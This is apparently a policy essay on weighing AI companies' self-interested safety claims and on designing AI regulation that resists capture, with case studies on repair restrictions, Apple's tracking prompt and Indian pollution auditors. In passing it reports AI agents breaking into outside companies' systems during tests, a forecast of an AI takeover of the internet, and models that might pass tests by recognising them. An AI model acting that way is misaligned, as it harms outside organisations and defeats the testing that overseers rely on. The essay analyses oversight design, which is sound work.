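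People who start from different estimates will still disagree after hearing the same warning. A legislator who began at 0.05 would move only to 0.07 after the profitable warning and to 0.32 after the costly one. She and her colleague might therefore vote differently even if both reasoned correctly.

A second warning from a company that would profit from it would raise the first legislator's estimate from 0.39 to 0.49, but only if the second company reached its view independently. Anthropic and OpenAI published their proposals within hours of each other on 30 November. They have similar commercial interests and read each other's work, so their warnings together are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

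### What it takes to show capture

Deciding whether an industry has captured a rule requires a different kind of evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, expect anyone who alleges capture to define the public interest clearly enough for others to dispute the definition, and to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They also expect evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

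Suspicion of a safety claim usually rests only on a motive and a beneficiary. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every rule makes somebody better off, so a search for winners always succeeds. An industry can also benefit by accident, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit it. Carpenter and Moss compare a hasty charge of regulatory capture to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbours heard them arguing days earlier.

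Even an incriminating document may prove little. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". The letter shows that one well-placed man expected the railways to capture their regulator, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

In another well-known case, the Federal Radio Commission refused in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasting. Historians commonly attributed the refusal to the quiet influence of existing stations that wanted to keep competitors out, but Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that the records contain essentially no evidence of this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the refusal, because it kept costs down and protected reception.

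Carpenter and Moss admit that the standard will miss some real capture because companies hide their intentions. They don't think even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the regulator that kept new airlines out for decades, fully meets it. Defining the public interest is also difficult. ProMarket's partial solution is to use the aims that legislators wrote into the statute, but this helps little with frontier AI in Washington, where Congress has passed no such statute.

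By this standard, the companies' requests of September 2026 were at most an attempt at capture, because no policy had changed by the end of November. The narrowing of SB 1047 in 2024 comes closer to capture, because Anthropic asked for changes and got much of what it wanted. But a critic would still have to show that the narrower bill served the public worse than the original.

Proof of capture also doesn't show that officials should scrap a rule. Suppose a rule prevents 20 units of harm and imposes a burden of 10 units. If companies' influence reduces the benefit by 4, the public is still 6 units better off than without the rule. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture and suspect that it is common. If the influence reduced the benefit by 12, the rule would do net harm. They call this strong capture, and officials should then replace or repeal the rule.

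### Manufacturers against repair shops

Two regulators have tested claims that a company's restriction protected its customers. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held a workshop on why manufacturers make their products hard to repair. Manufacturers were gluing parts in place and withholding spare parts and diagnostic software from independent shops. They argued that these restrictions protected people from injury and data theft, but the restrictions also sent repair work to the manufacturers' own networks.

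The FTC asked everyone involved for comments and empirical research, specifically including data on the risks of independent repair. According to Grist's *Should customers be able to repair their devices?*, the manufacturers documented one relevant accident, in 2011, when a phone overheated on a plane after a faulty unauthorised repair. They supplied no data showing that their own technicians were more careful. Fight to Repair's *FTC Report Slams OEM Restrictions on Repair* quotes the FTC as finding no empirical evidence that independent shops were more likely to misuse customers' data.

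The FTC voted 4–0 in May 2021 to send its findings to Congress, reporting "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications. In its later *Nixing the Fix California Senate Judiciary Committee Testimony*, it reminded the state's senators that independent garages routinely repair cars, which contain petrol and battery acid.

The manufacturers' failure to produce evidence of botched repairs counts against their safety claims, because they had a strong incentive to provide it and customers presumably brought many such repairs to them. The FTC still didn't prove that independent repair is safe, since it mostly assessed what other people sent it, and a burned thumb in a small shop may never be recorded.

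The findings had no legal force. The FTC promised in its *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Repair Restrictions* to put more effort into enforcing existing warranty, antitrust and consumer-protection law. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at the White House Convening*, Khan lists actions against Harley-Davidson, the generator maker Westinghouse and the grill maker Weber. The FTC also noted in the policy statement that some designs make independent repairs less safe, so a manufacturer can help create the danger it cites.

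Apple made a better safety argument in Oregon in 2024, when legislators were considering a strong repair law. More Perfect Union's *Apple's About-Face on Right to Repair* reports that John Perry, an Apple manager, told legislators that 90% of third-party phone batteries fell short of the standards Apple must meet, and that a bad battery could suddenly overheat. If his figure is right, the danger deserves attention. But it is a reason to set a safety standard for every battery on sale, not to let Apple decide which ones its customers may use.

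### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's privacy rules were harder to judge because the danger they addressed was real. In April 2021 the company began requiring other developers' iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users for advertising. The prompt, called App Tracking Transparency, gave people a simple way to refuse, and it also threatened the income of apps that relied on targeted advertising.

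Groups representing advertisers and publishers, which had an obvious interest of their own, had complained to France's competition regulator six months earlier. The regulator declined to block the prompt while it investigated. In its final decision on 31 March 2025, it accepted Apple's aim of protecting personal data but found Apple's way of pursuing it neither necessary nor proportionate (Autorité de la concurrence, *Targeted advertising*).

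Agreeing to Apple's prompt didn't count as valid consent under French privacy law, so publishers had to show a second one. Users therefore had to agree to tracking twice, though one refusal was enough to block it. Apple asked for no consent in its own apps until a later version of its software, and then asked only once. Small publishers suffered most because they depended on data from other companies, while Google and Meta had plenty of their own.

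The competition regulator also asked France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, whether a less burdensome prompt would protect users equally well. The CNIL said that a small change would keep the protection and remove the need to ask users twice. Because the CNIL's job is to defend privacy, Apple couldn't easily dismiss its answer as a competitor's complaint.

The Autorité de la concurrence fined Apple €150 million, less than four hours of its sales, and made it publish a summary of the decision on its website for a week. Capital Brief's *Apple hit with 150m fine over tracking system* reports that the regulator did not order specific changes to the prompt and left Apple to decide how to comply. Apple appealed, and *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency* reports that the Paris Court of Appeal had not ruled on the merits as of April 2026.

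### Five tests

The two cases suggest some questions to ask about a safety claim from an interested party:

1. Is there evidence of the danger from someone who doesn't profit by it?
2. Would a less restrictive remedy work about as well?
3. Would the rule bind the speaker too, at a real cost?
4. Does the speaker accept liability for the harm it causes?
5. Has the speaker kept its position when its interest changed?

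When there is good independent evidence of a danger, readers can judge whether it exists without considering the speaker's motive. The questions about cost, liability and consistency are more useful when only the company has seen the evidence, as is often the case with unreleased AI models. But the answers can mislead. A company can profit from a rule that binds it if the rule burdens its rivals more, and it may change its position because it has learned something.

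Dickinson would nearly always find a less restrictive remedy in the ordinary law of negligence and fraud, which already covers new technologies. Liability works well for harms a company can afford to pay for. But it gives a company much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because bankruptcy limits how much the company can lose.

AI companies' warnings now have some independent support. Hugging Face discovered the attack on it before OpenAI did. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September 2026 that Gemini had broken into three companies that May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, admitted in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a badly configured test. Neither company gained much by these admissions,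 so the admissions resemble the warnings in the table that went against the speaker's interests. They are good evidence that current models attack outsiders when tests go wrong, but much weaker evidence for Amodei's forecast that a group of AI systems could soon take over the internet.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has made some sacrifices for its stated beliefs. It delayed training by six weeks, and it waits 14 days before using new frontier models in capabilities research. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Diario TI. In October, Amodei wrote that by holding back the Mythos model from February to June, the company had probably lost much of its several-month lead.

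There is also evidence against taking Anthropic's promises at face value. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models in November, ten days before its shares began trading. Outsiders can't check when training would otherwise have begun or whether anyone observes the 14 days. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes.

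Anthropic had some legal reason to be truthful about the delay, because it had disclosed the delay to investors in October as a risk to the business, and a company that lies in a prospectus can face lawsuits. It's harder to say what the delay cost Anthropic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

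TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (June 2026) reported the company's view that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. A commenter on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional account of Anthropic stopping alone, argues that without revenue the company might be unable to pay for the computing power its safety research needs, and that other companies might not take over the work.

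If that's right, Anthropic's failure to pause is weak evidence of bad faith. Suppose a sincere company would pause alone 20% of the time and a cynical one 2% of the time, and an observer starts out thinking the company is equally likely to be either. If the company pauses, the observer should become about 91% confident that it is sincere. If it doesn't, the observer's confidence should fall only from 50% to about 45%.

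The company's lobbying is harder to reconcile with its essays. In June Amodei wrote that officials should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. But the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, would have let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model. The department would have needed a federal judge's approval, and the model would have had to pose an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. By the end of November Amodei was again calling for officials to have broad powers to block models.

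The draft may have been a compromise meant to pass a hostile Congress, and an Anthropic employee said within days that the company would revise the clause overriding state laws. Still, a company that asks for stricter rules in public than in private is harder to believe on the details of regulation, whatever it thinks of the danger.

Anthropic does better on who would bear the burden. Amodei doesn't want compliance with a safety law to protect companies from lawsuits. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he says Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whose exemptions fit that description.

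Some observers consider Anthropic's leaders sincere. After years of assessing corporate claims, Albergotti (2025) concludes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that the leaders "aren't faking it". He also quotes the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who believes Anthropic's employees are worried but says the company benefits from presenting the problem as solvable, because that makes it acceptable to keep building AI.

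Shapira's objection suggests looking for bias in Amodei's reassurance rather than his warning. Amodei warns that AI is dangerous, but he also says it can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic's whole business depends on that reassurance, so its profit motive is clearer there. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong.

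### OpenAI

OpenAI halted more of its work in 2026 than Anthropic did. It paused part of its training for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped other training and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Shelving a finished product is expensive, so it is better evidence of real concern than an essay would be.

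But these halts followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked or probed other organisations' systems. A company has to fix such faults and limit its legal exposure even if it doubts that AI threatens humanity. The halts are therefore better evidence that OpenAI took its own failures seriously than that it believes in the larger threat. They were also short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted its hold on the large training run. By the end of November, Diario TI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra received a high rating for its ability to improve itself.

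In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI asks every frontier developer to commit to never building superintelligence if doing so would mean losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that the statement sets no numerical limit or timetable, so a company could sign without changing its plans.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but wanted to strengthen it in 2026. The Hugging Face attack gave the company new evidence of danger and also damaged its reputation, and either could explain the change equally well. A clearer test would be whether OpenAI still supports monitoring duties after a long period without incidents, when it no longer needs the goodwill.

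### Nvidia

The same tests apply to people who say the danger is exaggerated. The Associated Press reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang assured Trump that alarm about AI was excessive and that companies could pace themselves. This belongs with the profitable reassurances in the table, because a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip sales. It should lower a listener's estimate of the danger a little.

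Huang has a reasonable case for letting companies pace themselves. This is less restrictive than a law, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that a company can slow down without one. Speaking out also carried some commercial risk, because he contradicted important customers, including Anthropic, in which Nvidia had agreed to invest.

However, KTVU lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which count against his claim about alarm. Voluntary pacing binds nobody, especially not a chipmaker. If he is wrong, the victims of an attack would probably sue the model's developer before suing Nvidia. His views on export controls and on a slowdown have both matched Nvidia's interest in selling more chips, so nobody has seen what he would say if the two conflicted. He could make his reassurance more convincing by offering to share the liability for harm done by models trained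 on Nvidia's chips, which would cost Nvidia very little if the danger is as small as he thinks.

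## Designing AI rules that resist political use

Outsiders can't be sure that the leaders of Nvidia, Anthropic or the Pentagon mean what they say about the dangers of AI. Legislators can write rules that work tolerably well even if those leaders are insincere, by limiting what a rule's supporters can gain from it. Every such limit has drawbacks, and people who want to exploit the rule will look for ways around the limit.

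| How someone can exploit a safety rule | Safeguard | Cost | How the safeguard can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading firm backs duties that newcomers can't afford | Lighter duties for small firms, and an expiry date | Small developers get less scrutiny | The firm lobbies to extend the duties later |
| The firm gets its own methods written into the tests | Published standards that any qualified body can apply | Developers can train models to pass a known test | Firms dominate the committees that write the standards |
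| The firm picks a lenient tester | Testers whom somebody else assigns and pays | Each new tester needs time to learn the firm's systems | Testers hope for jobs or other business from the firm |
| The firm supplies the only experts officials can consult | Public technical staff and independent research money | Salaries far above normal public pay | The experts leave for the industry |
| Officials punish a critic in the name of security | Narrow powers, written reasons and court review | Slower action against real threats | Judges defer to secret evidence |
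| Powerful states impose limits on weaker ones | Money, access and votes for the weaker states | The help may have military uses | The help never arrives |

### Who has to comply, and for how long

SB 53's revenue threshold spares most start-ups, but a company that crosses it takes on the full duties at once, and their cost could cancel out the profit from growing to $600 million in revenue. If the duties instead increased evenly between $500 million and $1 billion in revenue, that growth would add $10 million to the profit of the company in the earlier example and only $2 million to its compliance costs, a fifth of the full amount. Lawmakers could scale fees, staffing requirements and the frequency of audits this way, but not duties that can't be divided, such as testing a model.

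Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Legislators could require such a company to test its models, and could also pay part of the cost themselves. In the worked example of market entry, incumbents gained nothing from a rule if the newcomer paid half as much as they did.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball proposes regulating frontier companies as a whole, including the models they use only internally, because thresholds based on a model's characteristics apply to smaller and smaller firms over time. This would have covered the tests during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But it would not cover a small company with a dangerous model, so a legislature might need model-based thresholds too.

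An expiry date, or *sunset clause*, makes legislators reconsider a rule, though they may not do so carefully. In 2001 Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. In 1994 it passed a ten-year federal ban on assault weapons, which it later let lapse. A sunset clause favours a rule's opponents, because the rule ends if legislators do nothing. Requirements that can keep competitors out, such as licensing, should therefore lapse unless legislators renew them. A duty to report accidents excludes hardly anyone and can safely continue until legislators repeal it. Before legislators decide whether to renew or repeal a rule, a body that doesn't administer it should publish what it has cost and how many new companies have entered the market.

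### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An AI regulator could publish its methods and pass marks, as the FCC did for telephones in Part 68, but keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. Even a good standard achieves little if testers lie about the results.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to make auditors more honest. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules barred auditing firms from serving a plant for more than three years running and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take and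 analyse the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom they paid 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund, whatever the report said. The other plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Engineering colleges that couldn't compete for these audits made unannounced visits and repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

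The colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

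The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particle limit, where the colleges found 14%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured actual pollution and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are given less weight. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within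 the limits hardly rose.

The regulator's habits probably explain this. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its power, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants responded to honest reports when they expected punishment. An honest evaluator inside an AI company would similarly achieve little if nobody acted on the findings.

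Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They can't say which part of the system mattered most, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors and the people who check them might collude over a longer period.

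Applying the system to AI would be harder. Forty-two auditing firms worked at these plants in the first year, but only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, so a random draw might have only two candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

AI testers would also need more frequent checks. If checkers repeat a fifth of the work, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰), while an AI tester who fakes three tests has a 51% chance (0.8³). Checkers would have to repeat more than half of the tests to catch that tester nine times out of ten.

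### California's two auditing laws

Companies hired their own auditors in every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of. After Enron collapsed, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly. Congress instead created a body to oversee auditors, and companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

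California has made the same choice for AI. On 9 September 2026, the day OpenAI published its request for federal rules, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation can take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This bars companies from paying for a favourable result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

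SB 813 doesn't require any company to have an audit. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The working groups that advise on standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge will be useful, but they could also favour the methods their employers already use. The law doesn't reserve seats for consumer or labour groups, though the agency may consult them.

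The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, names Fathom, an outside organisation, as the bill's source. Ball held a fellowship at Fathom when he wrote his plan for private governance. The earlier draft would have created a state commission on AI safety, but legislators later dropped the commission.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California law without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work, retaliate against whistleblowers, or assign anyone to an audit who had a material role in the audited work during the previous year. They must describe any gaps in the evidence they received. But the audit report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

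Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's code instead of AB 1405's independence rules, an exemption that earlier drafts lacked. A professional code may not be enough to keep auditors independent, since Arthur Andersen was subject to one when it approved Enron's accounts.

The register's fees could keep small auditors out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill, and the final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through fees. If the register cost $5 million a year and 50 auditors signed up, the agency would have to charge each of them $100,000 a year to recover the full cost. Accenture could easily pay that, but a university laboratory might not be able to.

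### Expertise that companies don't control

A regulator without its own engineers has to rely on engineers who work for someone else. Hiring a hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than half of what the two AI political networks spent on the 2026 midterms. But public employees answer to ministers, and a minister who wants to embarrass foreign developers or protect a favoured company can ask for tests that do so. A testing office therefore needs a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss and the right to publish without their approval.

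Companies can also hire the specialists away, and research on such moves gives mixed results. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers. By contrast, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later left for firms that defend clients against the agency had mostly enforced the law more vigorously, perhaps to advertise their skill.

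Together, these findings support a narrow ban on inspectors joining a company they have just inspected. A ban on working anywhere in the industry would discourage good candidates from becoming inspectors. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months before working for a company they had audited. The final version only forbids them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they can start negotiating the day after it ends.

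Independent research needs money that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has received about half of its core funding from the American government and half from vehicle manufacturers since 1980. In the 1990s industry groups attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute had outside scientists reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 they confirmed the main result. A similar fund for AI could pay for salaries and for the computing power academics need to study large models. It would fail if the government and AI companies both preferred to avoid a question, such as how the military uses AI.

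In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving the public its own representative in dealings between regulators and companies. They observed that a regulator and a company often achieve more by cooperating than by fighting, but that cooperation also makes capture easier. Under *tripartism*, a public-interest group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and be able to sue to enforce the law if the regulator didn't. A company would then have to win over two organisations, and a regulator who tried to make a corrupt deal would risk being exposed by the group. Britain has a partial version in workplaces, where safety representatives appointed by trade unions can inspect the premises and the employer's safety documents.

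Ayres and Braithwaite knew that companies could capture the group too, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place. The risk of capture matters for AI because some safety groups depend on money from investors in Anthropic. Rules could require any group that wanted the seat to name its donors and face a challenge from other groups every few years. The group would also need security clearance to read about dangerous capabilities, which would let the government influence who serves. A zealous group might reject every compromise and end useful cooperation as well as corrupt cooperation.

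### Four forms of regulator

In the summer of 2026, according to a Lawfare podcast, the heads of the three leading AI laboratories proposed different kinds of regulator. Amodei wanted officials who could block unsafe models. Sam Altman wanted an international system modelled on nuclear governance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

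The powers Amodei proposes would require a licensing agency, the kind of body with the clearest authority. Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Waiting for a licence hurts new companies most, because they may have nothing else to sell in the meantime. Deadlines help, but they can lead to unsafe approvals. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that medicines the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though the FDA disputed the data. The government could also withhold a licence from a company that criticises it.

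FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation, but it has the equivalent of its own judges (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The SEC can approve, change or veto its rules. According to the Cato Institute, FINRA and its predecessors relied on people from the industry to write rules, inspect firms and expel members. In June, Google adopted this structure in a plan for AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities.

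The idea quickly gained supporters. Hassabis published his version in July, and days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one, which the White House was reviewing. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful, and that even Sacks saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Sacks also complained that month that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models.

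Stockbroking is a poor guide to how such a body would work in AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, reserves board seats for small ones, and has more public board members than industry ones. An AI body might have six members, with no small firms to represent. Lawfare suggests it could build partly on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already includes every major American laboratory except Musk's xAI. xAI's competitors might then write its rules, which is close to what Sacks objected to in September.

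Courts may also limit what a private regulator can do. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body might face the same delay in blocking a release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports a private regulator for AI because federal rulemaking is too slow, though it mentions an earlier Examiner article that attacked such bodies as opaque and unaccountable.

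In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a system of competing private regulators. A government would set the result it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that could show they achieved it, and every company would have to buy the services of one. Hadfield and Clark think that legislatures lack the technical skill to write detailed rules, but that leaving standards to industry takes choices about values away from elected officials. Their system would leave those choices to the government, while the private regulators compete to find good methods.

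Clark works at Anthropic, which might become a customer of these regulators, but he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before the company existed. The plan has a weakness like the one in Gujarat, because a company that picks its own regulator can look for a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit the regulators' results. This works for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but works badly for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, since careless and careful regulators would both have perfect records.

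Liability needs no new agency, and juries have no committees through which companies could influence them, but companies can still capture the legislature that writes the law. In 1957 Congress limited the total damages for a nuclear accident to $560 million, to encourage companies to build reactors. Ball's plan would likewise shield certified AI developers from some lawsuits. AI companies also hold most of the evidence a victim would need in court.

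| Form | Who could capture it | How | Best protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | Large applicants and the government of the day | Slow reviews hold up newcomers, and officials refuse licences to critics | Published criteria, deadlines and appeals to a court |
| Industry-funded body | Its largest members | They write tests they already pass and threaten to stop paying | Compulsory fees, a public majority on the board and government approval of its rules |
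| Licensed private regulators | The companies they regulate | Companies move to the most lenient regulator | Assignment by the government, with repeat tests |
| Liability | Companies likely to be sued | They obtain limits on damages and withhold evidence | Compulsory insurance and access to company records |

The Council on Foreign Relations thinks choosing the form of the regulator was never the hard part. That seems right, because any of the first three forms can fail if the regulated companies control its funding. Legislators can also combine them. A small public agency could set the pass mark and assign private testers, and courts could still hear claims from people a model had harmed.

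### Limits on governments

A government can misuse any of these bodies, and it can misuse security labels even more easily. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic survived in one court largely because the statute at issue there was worded more broadly. A better statute would name the conduct that justifies a label, such as sabotage, secret access or foreign control. It would exclude restrictions that a supplier had openly written into its contract, and it would limit the label's effect to the department's own purchases and work done for it. It would also require officials to give written reasons and hear the company's answer before the label took effect, except in an emergency lasting a few weeks.

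American courts have already required the government to disclose or justify its evidence in some national security cases. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell wind farms near a Navy site. In 2021 the Pentagon labelled the phone maker Xiaomi a Chinese military company, partly because its founder had received a state award. Judge Rudolph Contreras found the evidence too weak and suspended the label, and the Pentagon soon withdrew it.

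A hostile supplier can learn what investigators know from written reasons, so a judge must be able to read the secret part of those reasons in private. Judges may then believe whatever they read, since nobody in the room can contradict it. Appointing an independent lawyer with security clearance to argue the supplier's side would help.

A weaker state needs a reason to accept limits that a stronger one proposes. The Montreal Protocol is the best model. China and India stayed out of it at first, because replacing CFCs would cost them money and richer countries had done most of the damage to the ozone layer. The treaty already gave poorer countries ten more years to make most of the cuts, and in 1990 governments agreed to create a fund to pay those countries' extra costs. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in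 1992.

An AI agreement could offer computing power for hospitals and universities, access to tested models, and votes on standards. The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose could also work across borders, so a small country could accept a test by a regulator licensed elsewhere instead of building its own laboratory. But computing power has military uses, and donors can stop giving once they have what they want. Exchanging a little access for a little inspection each year would limit what either side could lose, and would avoid the dispute over who should go first that defeated the Baruch Plan.

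### Rewriting a testing rule

Suppose a state wants developers to test frontier models before deploying them, and a leading developer's lawyers offer to help draft the rule. The middle column shows the lawyers' hypothetical draft, and the right-hand column shows a revision.

| Clause | The leading firm's draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | New models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Models already on sale are exempt. | Any model that reaches a published level of dangerous capability, including models on sale or in internal use. The state pays half the cost of testing for small developers. |
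| Tests | The current standard of an association of frontier developers | Tests for named dangers, such as whether a model can copy itself to outside computers. An agency publishes the methods and pass marks. |
| Testers | An evaluator that the developer picks from the association's list and pays | An evaluator that the agency assigns for two years and pays from a levy on developers. Another body repeats half of the tests. |
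| Open-weight models | The developer must monitor every user and be able to withdraw the model. | Testers remove the model's refusals first, as a user could. The developer may publish it if it still passes. |
| Results | The developer sends the agency a confidential summary. | The agency receives everything and publishes the scores, with a reason for each redaction. |
| Timing | The agency has 30 days and may extend them without limit. | The agency has 30 days and may extend them once, for written reasons that the developer can challenge in court. |
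| Lawsuits | A developer that passes is not liable for harm. | Passing is evidence of care but doesn't decide the case. |
| Expiry | None | The rule lapses after four years unless the legislature renews it. |

The firm's draft exempts its existing products, lets its association change the standard at any time, and makes open-weight models illegal however harmless they are. Yet every clause has a respectable reason behind it. The firm's engineers do know the tests best, and withdrawing models that customers rely on would be disruptive.

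The revised draft costs more. If testing a model costs $2 million, repeating half of the tests adds $1 million. Of the $3 million total, a small developer would pay $1.5 million and the state would pay the rest. Developers would also need to find out whether their model reaches the dangerous level, so the agency would have to offer a cheap screening test. A model might pass that test by accident, or because it recognised the test. The clause on internal use would slow research, and a leading firm could fairly complain about that, but the Hugging Face attack came from models in internal use.

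The scope clause could still burden open-weight developers heavily. If models become dangerous enough, few open-weight models will pass once testers have removed the models' refusals, and the companies that sell access to closed models will profit. But the burden would come from a measured danger, and an open-weight developer could dispute the measurement, whereas under the firm's draft it would have nothing to dispute because it could never comply.

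If the firm still supports the revised draft, which gives it no immunity, no say over the tester and no protection from open-weight models, its concern about safety becomes easier to believe.

### Whether there is time for this

Someone who fears a disaster soon may think it irresponsible to spend time on such careful drafting. In September 2026, Amodei forecast an internet takeover in six to twelve months, but California's register of auditors won't open until 2029. Lawfare reports that Hassabis wanted his proposed body running before the end of 2026. If Amodei is right, a rule that favours his company but takes effect now could be worth more than a fair one that takes effect after the takeover. Companies that want no rule can also delay a bill by demanding another safeguard whenever it comes close to passing.

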